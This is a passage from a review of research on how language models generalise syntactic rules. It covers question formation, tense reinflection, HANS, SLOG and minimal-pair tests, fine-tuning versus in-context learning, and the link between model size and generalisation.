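Most of these figures are estimates. For the GPT models, Mueller and colleagues relied on a web page that OpenAI later took down and on other researchers' papers. Several of the models are closely related. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002, and Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code. The researchers used the 34-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama because it did best in preliminary trials.

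Each prompt contained eight ambiguous exemplars followed by one new sentence to transform. This section covers the direct prompts, in which the model answers without first writing out any reasoning. Without the exemplars, the models typically dropped the auxiliary and produced sentences such as "The newts saw the yak", or they answered with a label such as "True" that the prompt had not asked for. The researchers chose the prompt format by its accuracy on 100 other training examples. Both rules give the right answer to such examples, so the choice should not have favoured either one.

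They tested 100 in-distribution and 100 out-of-distribution sentences for each task. They argue that 100 is enough because the artificial grammar generates few distinct structures and the sentences differ mainly in their words. But a score from 100 independent items has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%, so small gaps between models could be due to chance.

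The models ran under different conditions. The GPT and PaLM models always produced the most probable next token, while the Llama models had a little randomness in their output. Mueller and colleagues also stored Llama 2's weights at reduced precision to fit the model on one GPU, which may have reduced its accuracy.

### Size and the order of the models

All ten models except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the tasks, judging by their high ID accuracy. Among these eight, OOD accuracy varied widely. Mueller and colleagues plot these scores without listing the numbers, so it is easier to say which models did better than by how much.

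Models with more parameters did not always generalise better. Llama 2 and CodeLlama generalised better than GPT-3, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, although PaLM has nearly eight times as many parameters as Llama 2 and about sixteen times as many as CodeLlama. CodeLlama has half as many parameters as Llama 2, but did better on the question task and about as well on the tense task. GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 were the strongest models overall. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 generalised better than GPT-3, although the researchers believe all three are the same size.

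Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence about scale than others. GPT-3 did poorly even on the ID test, so its OOD score is little evidence of which rule it tends to follow. A model that beats GPT-3 may simply be better at learning a task from a prompt. The comparison with GPT-3.5 also depends on a guess about that model's size, because OpenAI never published its number of parameters.

Mueller and colleagues rank both PaLM models below Llama 2 in their main results. However, for prompts that contain reasoning written as code, they list the PaLM models, but not Llama 2, among those with the highest OOD accuracy. The ranking may therefore depend on the prompt.

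The clearest comparison is between CodeLlama and Llama 2, because Meta disclosed the size of both and both learned the task. CodeLlama, the smaller model, did better on questions. However, it also had more training text, much more code and instruction tuning, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Which model counts as larger also depends on how scale is measured. Llama 2 has far fewer parameters than PaLM but was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

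### What the mistakes looked like

On questions, most errors came from the move-affirmative pattern rather than the linear rule. In this pattern, a model moves the non-negative auxiliary to the front, whichever clause it came from. This especially hurt the performance of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Such an error can be less serious than its score implies. In one example from Mueller and colleagues, "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" becomes "Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?" instead of a question beginning with "Hasn't". The output is a grammatical question with the relative clause intact and the auxiliary missing from the main clause, as move-main requires. A model that gives this answer may have correctly identified the main clause and lost only the "n't". Main auxiliary accuracy would still count the answer as wrong, so the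 metric could understate how well a model handles structure. The researchers did not count how many errors had this form.

The errors on tense reinflection fit the original two-rule design better. Most came from agree-recent, the linear rule that matches each verb to the nearest noun before it. Every model made verbs agree with their subjects more than half the time, but none did so consistently. A model can evidently use either rule on the same task, even with the same kind of prompt.

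### What the study could not settle

The study would be hard to repeat because OpenAI ended support for code-davinci-002, one of the strongest models, during the project, and the team regained access only through a research programme. The test sentences may also have been in the models' pretraining data. Bard, a Google chatbot that was not among the ten models, answered that its training data included HANS, a sentence-reasoning test also used in the study, but such answers are weak evidence.

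A more basic difficulty, noted earlier, is that a low OOD score has several possible causes. The ID test helps identify models that are poor at learning from examples, but distinguishing a poor grasp of syntax from a preference for surface features requires a different kind of test or a look inside the model.

### Tests on newer models

All ten models date from 2022 or 2023, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the ranking may not hold for current systems. Some later studies test related abilities, but they ask models to judge sentences rather than transform them.

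Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate the acceptability of sentences, including questions with the auxiliary moved correctly or incorrectly. The models reliably distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. This shows that they can recognise grammatical questions, but it does not show which rule they would infer from ambiguous examples.

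Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked inside six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt demonstrated a grammar with five sentences that followed it and five that broke it, and the model had to judge whether a new sentence followed it. Some were ordinary grammars of English, Italian and Japanese, while others depended on word position. One of these always put "doesn't" in the same position, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

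On average, the models judged ordinary English and Italian sentences more accurately than the position-based ones, and the gap was larger in bigger models. The researchers then found the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the judgments for each grammar. These sets overlapped much more between two ordinary grammars than between an ordinary grammar and a position-based one. When the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons for ordinary grammars with its average value, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell more than when they disabled other neurons. The effect was selective in Llama 3.1, Mistral and the larger Qwen model, but not in Llama 2 or the smaller Qwen model.

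Ordinary sentences are also more familiar than position-based ones, which could explain the whole pattern. To test this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced every English word with an invented one. The gap in accuracy shrank but did not disappear, and the neurons that mattered for ordinary English grammar also mattered for its nonsense version. This suggests that models have some mechanisms for processing sentence structure that do not depend on familiar words.

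This is still a limited test of structure. The ungrammatical versions of ordinary sentences only swapped the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so a model could detect them from neighbouring words without analysing any clause. If the result does hold for nested sentences, poor OOD scores would more likely mean that models fail to use structural information than that they lack it.

### Learning from a prompt and learning by fine-tuning

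Some of the models that learned from prompts did worse on questions than the much smaller T5 and mT5 did after fine-tuning in 2022. But the two experiments used different models and different numbers of examples, so comparing them cannot show whether learning from a prompt caused the worse results.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compares how pretrained models generalise from the same information when it is given in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, although fine-tuning did well in some cases where earlier work had found it failed.

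*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on artificial languages, whose strings the models could not have seen before. The researchers generated strings from nested grammars and gave them, without any instructions, to 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters. A model did well if it assigned higher probability to new strings from the language than to strings with a single mistake. The score, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives average scores by model family.

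| Model family | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because fine-tuning used up to 1,024 strings and the prompts at most 32. Every model scored nearly perfectly when fine-tuned on enough examples, but the models differed greatly in how well they learned from a prompt. Size was a poor predictor of in-context learning. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was in the top group, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was in the bottom one. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model also beat its 12-billion-parameter one.

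The choice of symbols may be part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but replaced its digits with letters or with tokens that were rare in pretraining. This hurt in-context learning much more than fine-tuning, and in-context learning did worst with the rare tokens. Two models of similar size may therefore differ because one had more training on the tokens in the prompt. The same could apply to sentences about newts and yaks, though nobody has tested that.

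Ghosh and colleagues measured out-of-distribution generalisation by teaching the models one grammar and testing them on versions of it with one to five rules changed. Both ways of learning did about equally well, and both generalised well only to the most similar grammar. This test shows how far a learned pattern extends to a slightly different language, whereas a syntax test, such as a question with a relative clause in its subject, shows which of two rules the model has adopted.

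The preferences a model brings to a task are easier to see when the task is simple. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with each pair labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the labels, and the researchers varied its angle. Llama 3 8B reached similar accuracy from a prompt and from fine-tuning.

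Its errors differed, though. When learning from a prompt, the model tended to label pairs by which number was larger, even when the true dividing line ran at another angle. This bias was strongest with few examples and still detectable with 200 per label. Fine-tuning produced a weaker version of it. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated in the prompt, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the same label.

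Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning keeps stronger habits from pretraining. That would fit the preference for affirmative auxiliaries, which the exemplars do not support and which eight exemplars might be too few to overcome. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples gives a model far more chance to lose such a habit, and in 2022 the fine-tuned models nearly always followed one of the two intended rules.

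*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) also found that accuracy was lower when the examples in a prompt fit several rules than when they pointed to one. This held for both of its tasks, which were to complete pairs such as a company and a person associated with it, and the gap generally grew as the prompts went from two examples to eight. In the question task, adding an example question with a relative clause in its subject would similarly make the rule clear. That would probably raise scores, but it would also remove the ambiguity that the test relies on.

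### How a model picks up a nested pattern

Much of the research on how models extract patterns from a prompt concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. For example, after "New York" has appeared once, an induction head helps the model predict "York" after the next "New".

This simple form fails when a token has had more than one successor. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged the same tokens into several fixed chunks, such as "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the chunks in random order. The token "c" leads to "a" in the first chunk and to "b" in the second, so a model has to work out which chunk it is in. In harder versions, the chunks themselves formed larger repeating chunks.

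Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. In their later layers, the researchers found what they call adaptive induction heads, which came to attend to the successor from the correct chunk as the sequence went on. Induction heads in earlier layers did not learn to do this. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much less accurate. Switching off the same number of other heads reduced accuracy far less.

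The adaptive heads depend on others, called context matching heads, which pass along information about the preceding tokens. When the researchers switched off one context matching head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the correct chunk. The researchers also found adaptive heads working in ordinary language. In a text that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, one such head favoured "Antonio" when the Alamo was the relevant clue.

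This is a convincing account of how a model learns repeated sequences, but it covers only part of what a syntactic rule requires. These sequences nest fixed strings inside longer fixed strings, which a model can recognise by comparing the tokens that came before. A new sentence about yaks has no earlier copy in the prompt, so to form the question, the model has to connect its main auxiliary with the main auxiliary in exemplars made of different words. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether their circuit can learn such abstract relationships.

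### Combining rules and following new ones

A model can generalise by applying a known rule to an unfamiliar sentence or by combining known rules in a new way. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ten sentence transformations, including passives and questions, and on some pairs of them. For example, turning "The artist applied the makeup for the photoshoot" into a passive and then a question gives "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?" The researchers then tested the model on new pairs of the same transformations.

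The model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right. When given the result of the first step, it got 82.7% of familiar pairs of transformations right but only 4.9% of new ones, which is evidence that it had learned particular combinations rather than steps it could freely recombine. Without that help, it scored 0% on both familiar and new pairs, so those scores can't show whether novelty made the task harder. The model was fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset, and the same test with exemplars in a prompt could turn out differently.

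In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow an instruction when the correct answer looks unlike anything in ordinary text. They described invented languages in plain English, without giving any examples. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 outputs from each for every task.

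One comparison used two prompts containing the same list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, while the other presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in the typical ordinary story and 57% in the typical invented-language story, so the model was not just repeating unusual text from its prompt. OLMo and Qwen3 with reasoning showed the same contrast, but Llama 3 showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

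The hardest tasks asked for translations under 15 or more constraints, with rules for word order, tense and family relationships. When the new language used letters, every model came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. When it used mainly digits and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt, the models differed widely. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama 3. GPT-4o is reportedly by far the largest of these models. Qwen3 did much worse without written reasoning.

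*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tested recent models on new grammars given in the prompt, and assessed the form of their outputs separately from the meaning. The models could keep to a grammar's surface form, but as the structures became more deeply nested and branched more, the meaning of their outputs rapidly stopped matching what the grammar required.

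## Do the same models do well on other tests of syntax?

If syntactic generalisation is a single ability, models that form questions and change tenses correctly should also do well on tests that need the same knowledge in another form. Several such tests require a model to draw inferences from sentences, translate them into logical notation or judge whether they are grammatical.

### Drawing inferences

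In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that it guarantees the hypothesis is true. Researchers often train models for this on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did well on MNLI by using shortcuts, and built a test called HANS around three of them:

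- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This wrongly leads from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken string of words inside it. This wrongly leads from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete branch of its parse tree, such as a clause. This wrongly leads from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

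All three shortcuts always give the answer "entailment", which is correct for half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS. A model that follows them scores 100% on the entailment pairs, 0% on the non-entailment pairs and 50% overall, the same as guessing. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy separately for each label.

MNLI does little to discourage the shortcuts. Its training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI were nearly always right on the entailment pairs, but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailment pairs. One of them, Google's pretrained transformer BERT, had done well in earlier tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it got 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer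 called the judge".

Mueller and colleagues gave HANS to the same ten models that they tested on questions and tenses. In each prompt, they showed the model eight examples from MNLI and then asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". They used 100 HANS pairs for each combination of shortcut and label, or 600 in all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models replied without writing out any reasoning. The last column is the average of the entailment and non-entailment scores.

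| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | Average of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 | 99 | 70 | 74 | 86.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 70 | 99 | 50 | 61 | 83.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 91 | 98 | 86 | 88 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 99 | 78 | 27 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 94 | 48 | 49 | 80.5 |
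| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 97 | 57 | 27 | 79 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 96 | 56 | 55 | 79 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 78 | 36 | 3 | 69.5 |
| GPT-3 | 56 | 82 | 86 | 76 | 85 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 39 | 82 | 27 | 9 | 60.5 |

The non-entailment score is misleading on its own. GPT-3 scores 82 to GPT-4's 64, even though it never properly learned the transformations. But GPT-3 also got 44% of the entailment pairs wrong, so its high score probably comes from a tendency to answer "no". A milder form of this tendency may explain part of text-davinci-002's 91, since it recognised only 72% of the valid inferences. Flan-PaLM had the opposite tendency, accepting all the valid inferences and most of the invalid ones. Averaging the two scores corrects for much of this, because a model that always gives the same answer gets 50.

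Code-davinci-002 has the highest average on HANS and was one of the two strongest models on the transformations, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo come last on both. The order in between is different. GPT-4 shared the lead on the transformations but is fifth on HANS. Text-davinci-003 is two points ahead of text-davinci-002 on HANS, although it generalised worse on the transformations. CodeLlama beat Llama 2 on questions but is two points behind it on HANS, level with PaLM. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much, because six models have averages between 79 and 83.5, and an average of about 80 over 600 pairs has a margin of error of roughly ±3 points.

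The differences between shortcuts are much larger. Llama 2 rejected 99% of the false inferences based on lexical overlap but only 27% of those based on constituents. The subsequence pairs are closest to the tense task, because a model that infers from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced makes the same mistake as agree-recent, the rule that matches a verb to the nearest noun. Even so, GPT-4 rejected only 48% of the false subsequence inferences and Llama 2 rejected 78%, the reverse of their order on the transformations. Not all subsequence pairs have this form, so the comparison is approximate.

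The constituent pairs test word meaning as well as syntax. "The artist slept" is a clause inside "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so a model could parse the sentence perfectly and still get the inference wrong if it ignored the meaning of "if". Flan-PaLM's score of 3% on these pairs is therefore not good evidence that it fails to represent sentence structure.

### Sentences with the same structure and different meanings

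*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) goes further in this direction with a newer inference test based on construction grammar, a theory that treats sentence patterns as having meanings of their own. In "She hammered the metal flat", the hammering makes the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same sequence of phrases, but the burial did not make the scholars alive. Neither a linear rule nor a phrase-structure rule separates the two sentences, so a model has to use what the words mean.

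GPT-4o scored 88% on a set of inferences about such patterns and 64% on a harder set in which a pattern has a lookalike with a different meaning. People scored 90% and 83% on the two sets. Mackintosh and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on a large set of generated examples of the same patterns. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 57% to 66% on the easier set, but only from 33% to 39% on the harder one, where guessing would give 33%. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on the easier set and one on the harder set. Fine-tuning therefore helped mainly on the inferences that the models were already better at.

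### Translating sentences into logic

In semantic parsing, a model translates a sentence into a formal statement of its meaning, called a logical form. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a widely used test of this kind. In its logical form for "Emma saw the dog", x₃ is a dog, x₁ is an event of seeing, Emma is the one who sees, and x₃ is what she sees. The subscripts are the positions of "saw" and "dog", counting from zero.

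COGS has a training set and 21 types of test sentence that differ from it systematically. Eighteen test lexical generalisation, which means interpreting a known word in a known structure that it has not appeared in before. For example, a model that has seen "Emma saw the dog" and "The cat ran" has to interpret "The dog ran". The other three types test structural generalisation, where the structure is new. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, compare lexical generalisation to filling in a template, and argue that structural generalisation is a more thorough test of human-like language use. Because most of COGS is lexical, a model can get a high overall score while failing nearly all the structural types.

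*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore extended COGS to 17 types of structural generalisation, with 1,000 test sentences for each. In one type, relative clauses are attached to objects in training ("Noah saw the cat that froze") and to subjects in the test ("The cat that froze smiled"). The question task is very similar, as it also leaves relative clauses in the subject for the test. Other types involve new kinds of question or deeper nesting than in training.

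Every model Li and colleagues tested scored at least 78% on COGS. On SLOG, a transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1%, T5 40.6% and the original LLaMA 40.1%. Pretraining helped, but much less than it had on the transformations. AM-Parser, a specialised system that combines word meanings with hand-written rules, scored 70.8%.

T5 and LLaMA have similar overall scores, but they succeed on different sentences. The table shows some of the 17 types. The last column is the best SLOG result of 2026, from a hybrid system described below.

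| New structure in the test | T5 | LLaMA | Hybrid system (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase in the subject: "The cake on the table burned." | 0.8% | 28.9% | 94.5% |
| Relative clause in the subject: "The cat that froze smiled." | 0.2% | 29.5% | 52.0% |
| Five to twelve nested prepositional phrases | 16.6% | 20.6% | 97.8% |
| Question about a passive subject: "Who was helped by Emma?" | 100% | 15.3% | 99.2% |
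| Question about a direct object: "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 98.5% | 8.6% | 99.6% |
| Question about an indirect object: "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 0.4% | 73.5% | 99.7% |
| All 17 types | 40.6% | 40.1% | 90.7% |

T5 nearly always interpreted questions like "What did Emma give to the cat?" correctly, but it almost never did so for questions like "Who did Noah give the cake to?". LLaMA was much better at the second kind than the first. LLaMA's results also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of about 18 percentage points on the passive and indirect-object questions. Averages over the whole test don't show these differences.

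In sentences like "A cat on the mat froze", the transformers often made the familiar error of treating the mat as the thing that froze, because it is closer to the verb. They did much better when the extra noun did not come between the verb and its argument. For example, T5 and LLaMA were right about 98% of the time on sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat". None of the transformers got any of the more deeply nested sentences right when the correct output was longer than every output in training. Length was only part of the problem, because they also often failed on deeper nesting when the output was no longer than those in training.

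Some of the failures come from the notation rather than the language. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental features of the COGS logical forms that strongly affect scores, and argues that they make COGS less valid as a test of meaning. Li and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by ignoring statement order and symbol numbering when marking answers. They also added 200 standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training set, so that models would see modified nouns near the start of an input. The sequence-to-sequence models still got nearly every sentence with a modified subject wrong.

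Recent progress on SLOG has come from systems that handle part of the grammar separately. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) used a frozen BERT to represent the words and trained a small network on top to work out how they combine, which reached 67.3%. The later *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) trained a small component to give each word a grammatical type, such as a verb that needs one noun phrase on its left and another on its right. A fixed program then combined the types. This system reached 75.9% with BERT and 90.7% with DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger pretrained model, but the DeBERTa version still scored only 52% on relative clauses in the subject.

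Wei's first system also shows that a middling score can come from all-or-nothing performance. It got 41.4% on questions that contain modified noun phrases, but when Wei sorted the 1,000 sentences into ten grammatical patterns, the system got every sentence right in six patterns and every sentence wrong in the other four. Wei attributes the failures to a lack of wh-questions (those with words such as "who" or "what") in the training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' training set includes simple wh-questions such as "What did Emma see?"

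None of this shows how well current large language models would do on SLOG. Wei's systems were designed for the test, and both of Wei's studies compare them with the 2023 scores for T5 and LLaMA.

### Choosing between two sentences

The most common syntax tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives the two sentences, as Arps and colleagues did, or prompt the model to say which is better English.

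Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct comparison of sentence probabilities on 735 sentence pairs from two standard collections, BLiMP and SyntaxGym. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and the OpenAI models text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Comparing probabilities was more accurate than prompting in nearly every case. Prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that asked whether a single sentence was good English. The models' answers agreed less with their probabilities when the task and prompt were further from plain next-word prediction.

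A model can therefore assign a higher probability to the right sentence and still give the wrong answer when someone asks about it. Hu and Levy conclude that a poor result from this kind of prompt does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, by analogy with a distinction linguists make about people. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the analogy. A person may correct a grammatical slip with more time, but a language model computes the same probabilities however long it has, so Katzir thinks its errors show the limits of its knowledge. Hu and Levy did not test prompts that included examples, which might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

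This matters for the transformation tests because they rely on prompts too. A model that fails to form a question from eight examples might still assign a higher probability to the correct question than to the incorrect one. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this for GPT-4 at the time, because the company did not release the necessary probabilities for its chat models.

Probability is an imperfect measure of grammaticality, because a common mistake such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table" may be more probable than a long, unusual but grammatical sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for a better measure inside six base models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish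 the originals from the damaged copies using a model's internal activity at the last token.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the grammatical sentence of a BLiMP pair the higher probability 78% of the time, and the classifier scored it higher about 84% of the time. The gap was larger when the sentences compared came from different pairs. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences that linguists labelled as acceptable or not, the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.69 for the probabilities and about 0.81 for the classifier. The classifier did worse than the probabilities at spotting sentences that are grammatical but implausible, which suggests that it picked up grammar more than meaning. It also worked to some extent on six other languages, although it had only seen English. But as with the recurrent networks of 2018, a model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can find in it.

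Even within BLiMP, accuracy varies by grammatical phenomenon. Judged by the probabilities it assigned, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 98% of the pairs that test reflexive pronouns ("The cats licked themselves" rather than "itself") and 82% of those that test subject–verb agreement. It was right on only 70% of those that test island effects, which are limits on where in a sentence a question word can come from.

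### How much depends on the test sentences

In Johnsen's rating study, GPT-4 correctly rated all the English yes/no questions with two auxiliaries and all the English sentences with parasitic gaps, an unusual construction in which one question word fills two gaps. It correctly rated 83% of English questions about two joined clauses, such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", but only 29% of Norwegian questions of the same kind.

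The perfect score on questions is weak evidence that a model prefers one rule to the other. Johnsen contrasts "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" with "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The "had" in the second sentence does not come from the statement, whereas the linear rule would move "is" and produce "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" A model could therefore reject Johnsen's version just because it is obviously garbled.

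Results on parasitic gaps can change greatly with the test sentences. In an earlier study, GPT-2 preferred the grammatical continuation in 5.6% of cases. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, noticed that many of the sentences were ambiguous. In "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon", for example, "John's" could mean "John is". Removing the ambiguous sentences raised the figure to 7.0%. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new sentences on a simpler pattern, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", and GPT-2 preferred the grammatical continuation in 60% of cases.

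There were only ten new test items, so 60% means six of them. The new sentences are also simpler in structure, so they may be easier for reasons other than the missing ambiguity. Still, the same GPT-2 model produced a gap this large between two sets of sentences for the same construction, which is a reason not to read much into a gap between two different tests.

### How far one result predicts another

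The most direct evidence that the abilities overlap comes from training a model on one task and testing it on another. Lindemann and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, first trained a model to perform syntactic transformations and then tested it on SLOG. It did better overall than the other general-purpose sequence-to-sequence models and narrowed the gap to AM-Parser, although its results varied considerably between sentence types. Training on syntactic transformations therefore seems to help a model interpret some, but not all, new structures.

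Different tests of grammatical judgement also seem to have something in common. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on BLiMP, whose errors are subtle, and it separated ordinary sentences from randomly damaged copies of them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 in all six models.

However, T5's results on one test were a poor guide to its results on another. After fine-tuning, it did well on questions and passives but correctly interpreted only 0.2% of the SLOG sentences with a relative clause in the subject. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since main auxiliary accuracy checks a single word and SLOG requires a complete logical form in an unfamiliar notation. But T5 got nearly all of some other SLOG sentence types right in the same notation, so formatting alone does not explain its low score on sentences with a relative clause in the subject.

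There is less evidence for the large models that learn from prompts, because few of them have taken the same tests. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 appear in both Mueller and colleagues' study and Hu and Levy's. GPT-4 was near the top on the transformations, in the middle on HANS and perfect on Johnsen's English questions. Very weak results seem to carry over to other tests more than strong ones do, as with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this may be because those models were poor at learning any task from exemplars. Among the models that do learn the tasks, the order on one test is a poor guide to the order on another, so an explanation for why one model beats another at forming questions may not hold for syntax in general.

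## Do larger models generalise better?

Larger models generalise better on average, but size is a poorer predictor of how well a model generalises syntactic rules than of how many facts it knows. A smaller model can also generalise better than a larger one. In the prompt experiments of Mueller and colleagues, for example, Llama 2 and CodeLlama generalised better than the far larger PaLM. Experiments on smaller models, whose size and shape researchers can control, show more clearly when size helps.

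### What it would mean for size to explain the scores

It is possible for larger models to usually do better even if scale does not fully explain the variance in scores, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. If scale fully explained the variance, two models of the same size would always score the same.

Researchers often measure the link with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. They rank the models once by size and once by score, and write d for the difference between a model's two ranks. For n models with no ties,

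ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose that five models, listed from smallest to largest, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th from the bottom by score. Two pairs of neighbours are swapped, which puts four models one place out, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The square of ρ is the share of the variance in the score ranks that the size ranks account for, which is 64% in this example. Ranks don't reflect how far apart the scores are, so ρ can be close to 1 even if the largest model is only slightly better than the smallest.

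### Adding layers and adding width

A transformer can grow in depth, which is its number of layers, or in width. Width includes the embedding size, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and the feed-forward width, which is the size of a processing step inside each layer.

Mueller and Linzen tested which dimensions of model size affect generalisation, using pretrained versions of T5 that Tay and colleagues released in 2022. Four were standard sizes, from 16 to 220 million parameters, which differ in both depth and width. The others matched the largest of these in all but one dimension. All had trained on about 34 billion words of web text.

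Mueller and Linzen fine-tuned each model on 100,000 ambiguous examples of questions or passives. Accuracy on the ID test generally reached 100% within the first 500 training steps, so they could not use it to predict which later version of a model would generalise best. They therefore saved each model every 500 steps and averaged its OOD accuracy over all the saved versions.

| OOD measure | Rank correlation with number of parameters | Share of variance in ranks |
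|---|---|---|
| Questions, whole sentence | 0.51 | 26% |
| Questions, main auxiliary | 0.58 | 34% |
| Passives, whole sentence | 0.75 | 56% |
| Passives, object | 0.43 | 18% |

All the correlations are statistically significant except the last, which is hard to interpret because most of the models moved the correct object every time, leaving little difference to explain. On questions, though, size accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variance in ranks. Main auxiliary accuracy correlated slightly more strongly with how well a model predicted unseen text (0.67) than with size.

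Mueller and Linzen fitted a straight line to whole-sentence accuracy against the number of parameters, rescaled to the same range as accuracy. Accuracy rose most steeply when the extra parameters came from added layers, with a slope of 0.70, compared with 0.25 for feed-forward width and 0.13 for embedding size. Changing the number of attention heads made little difference.

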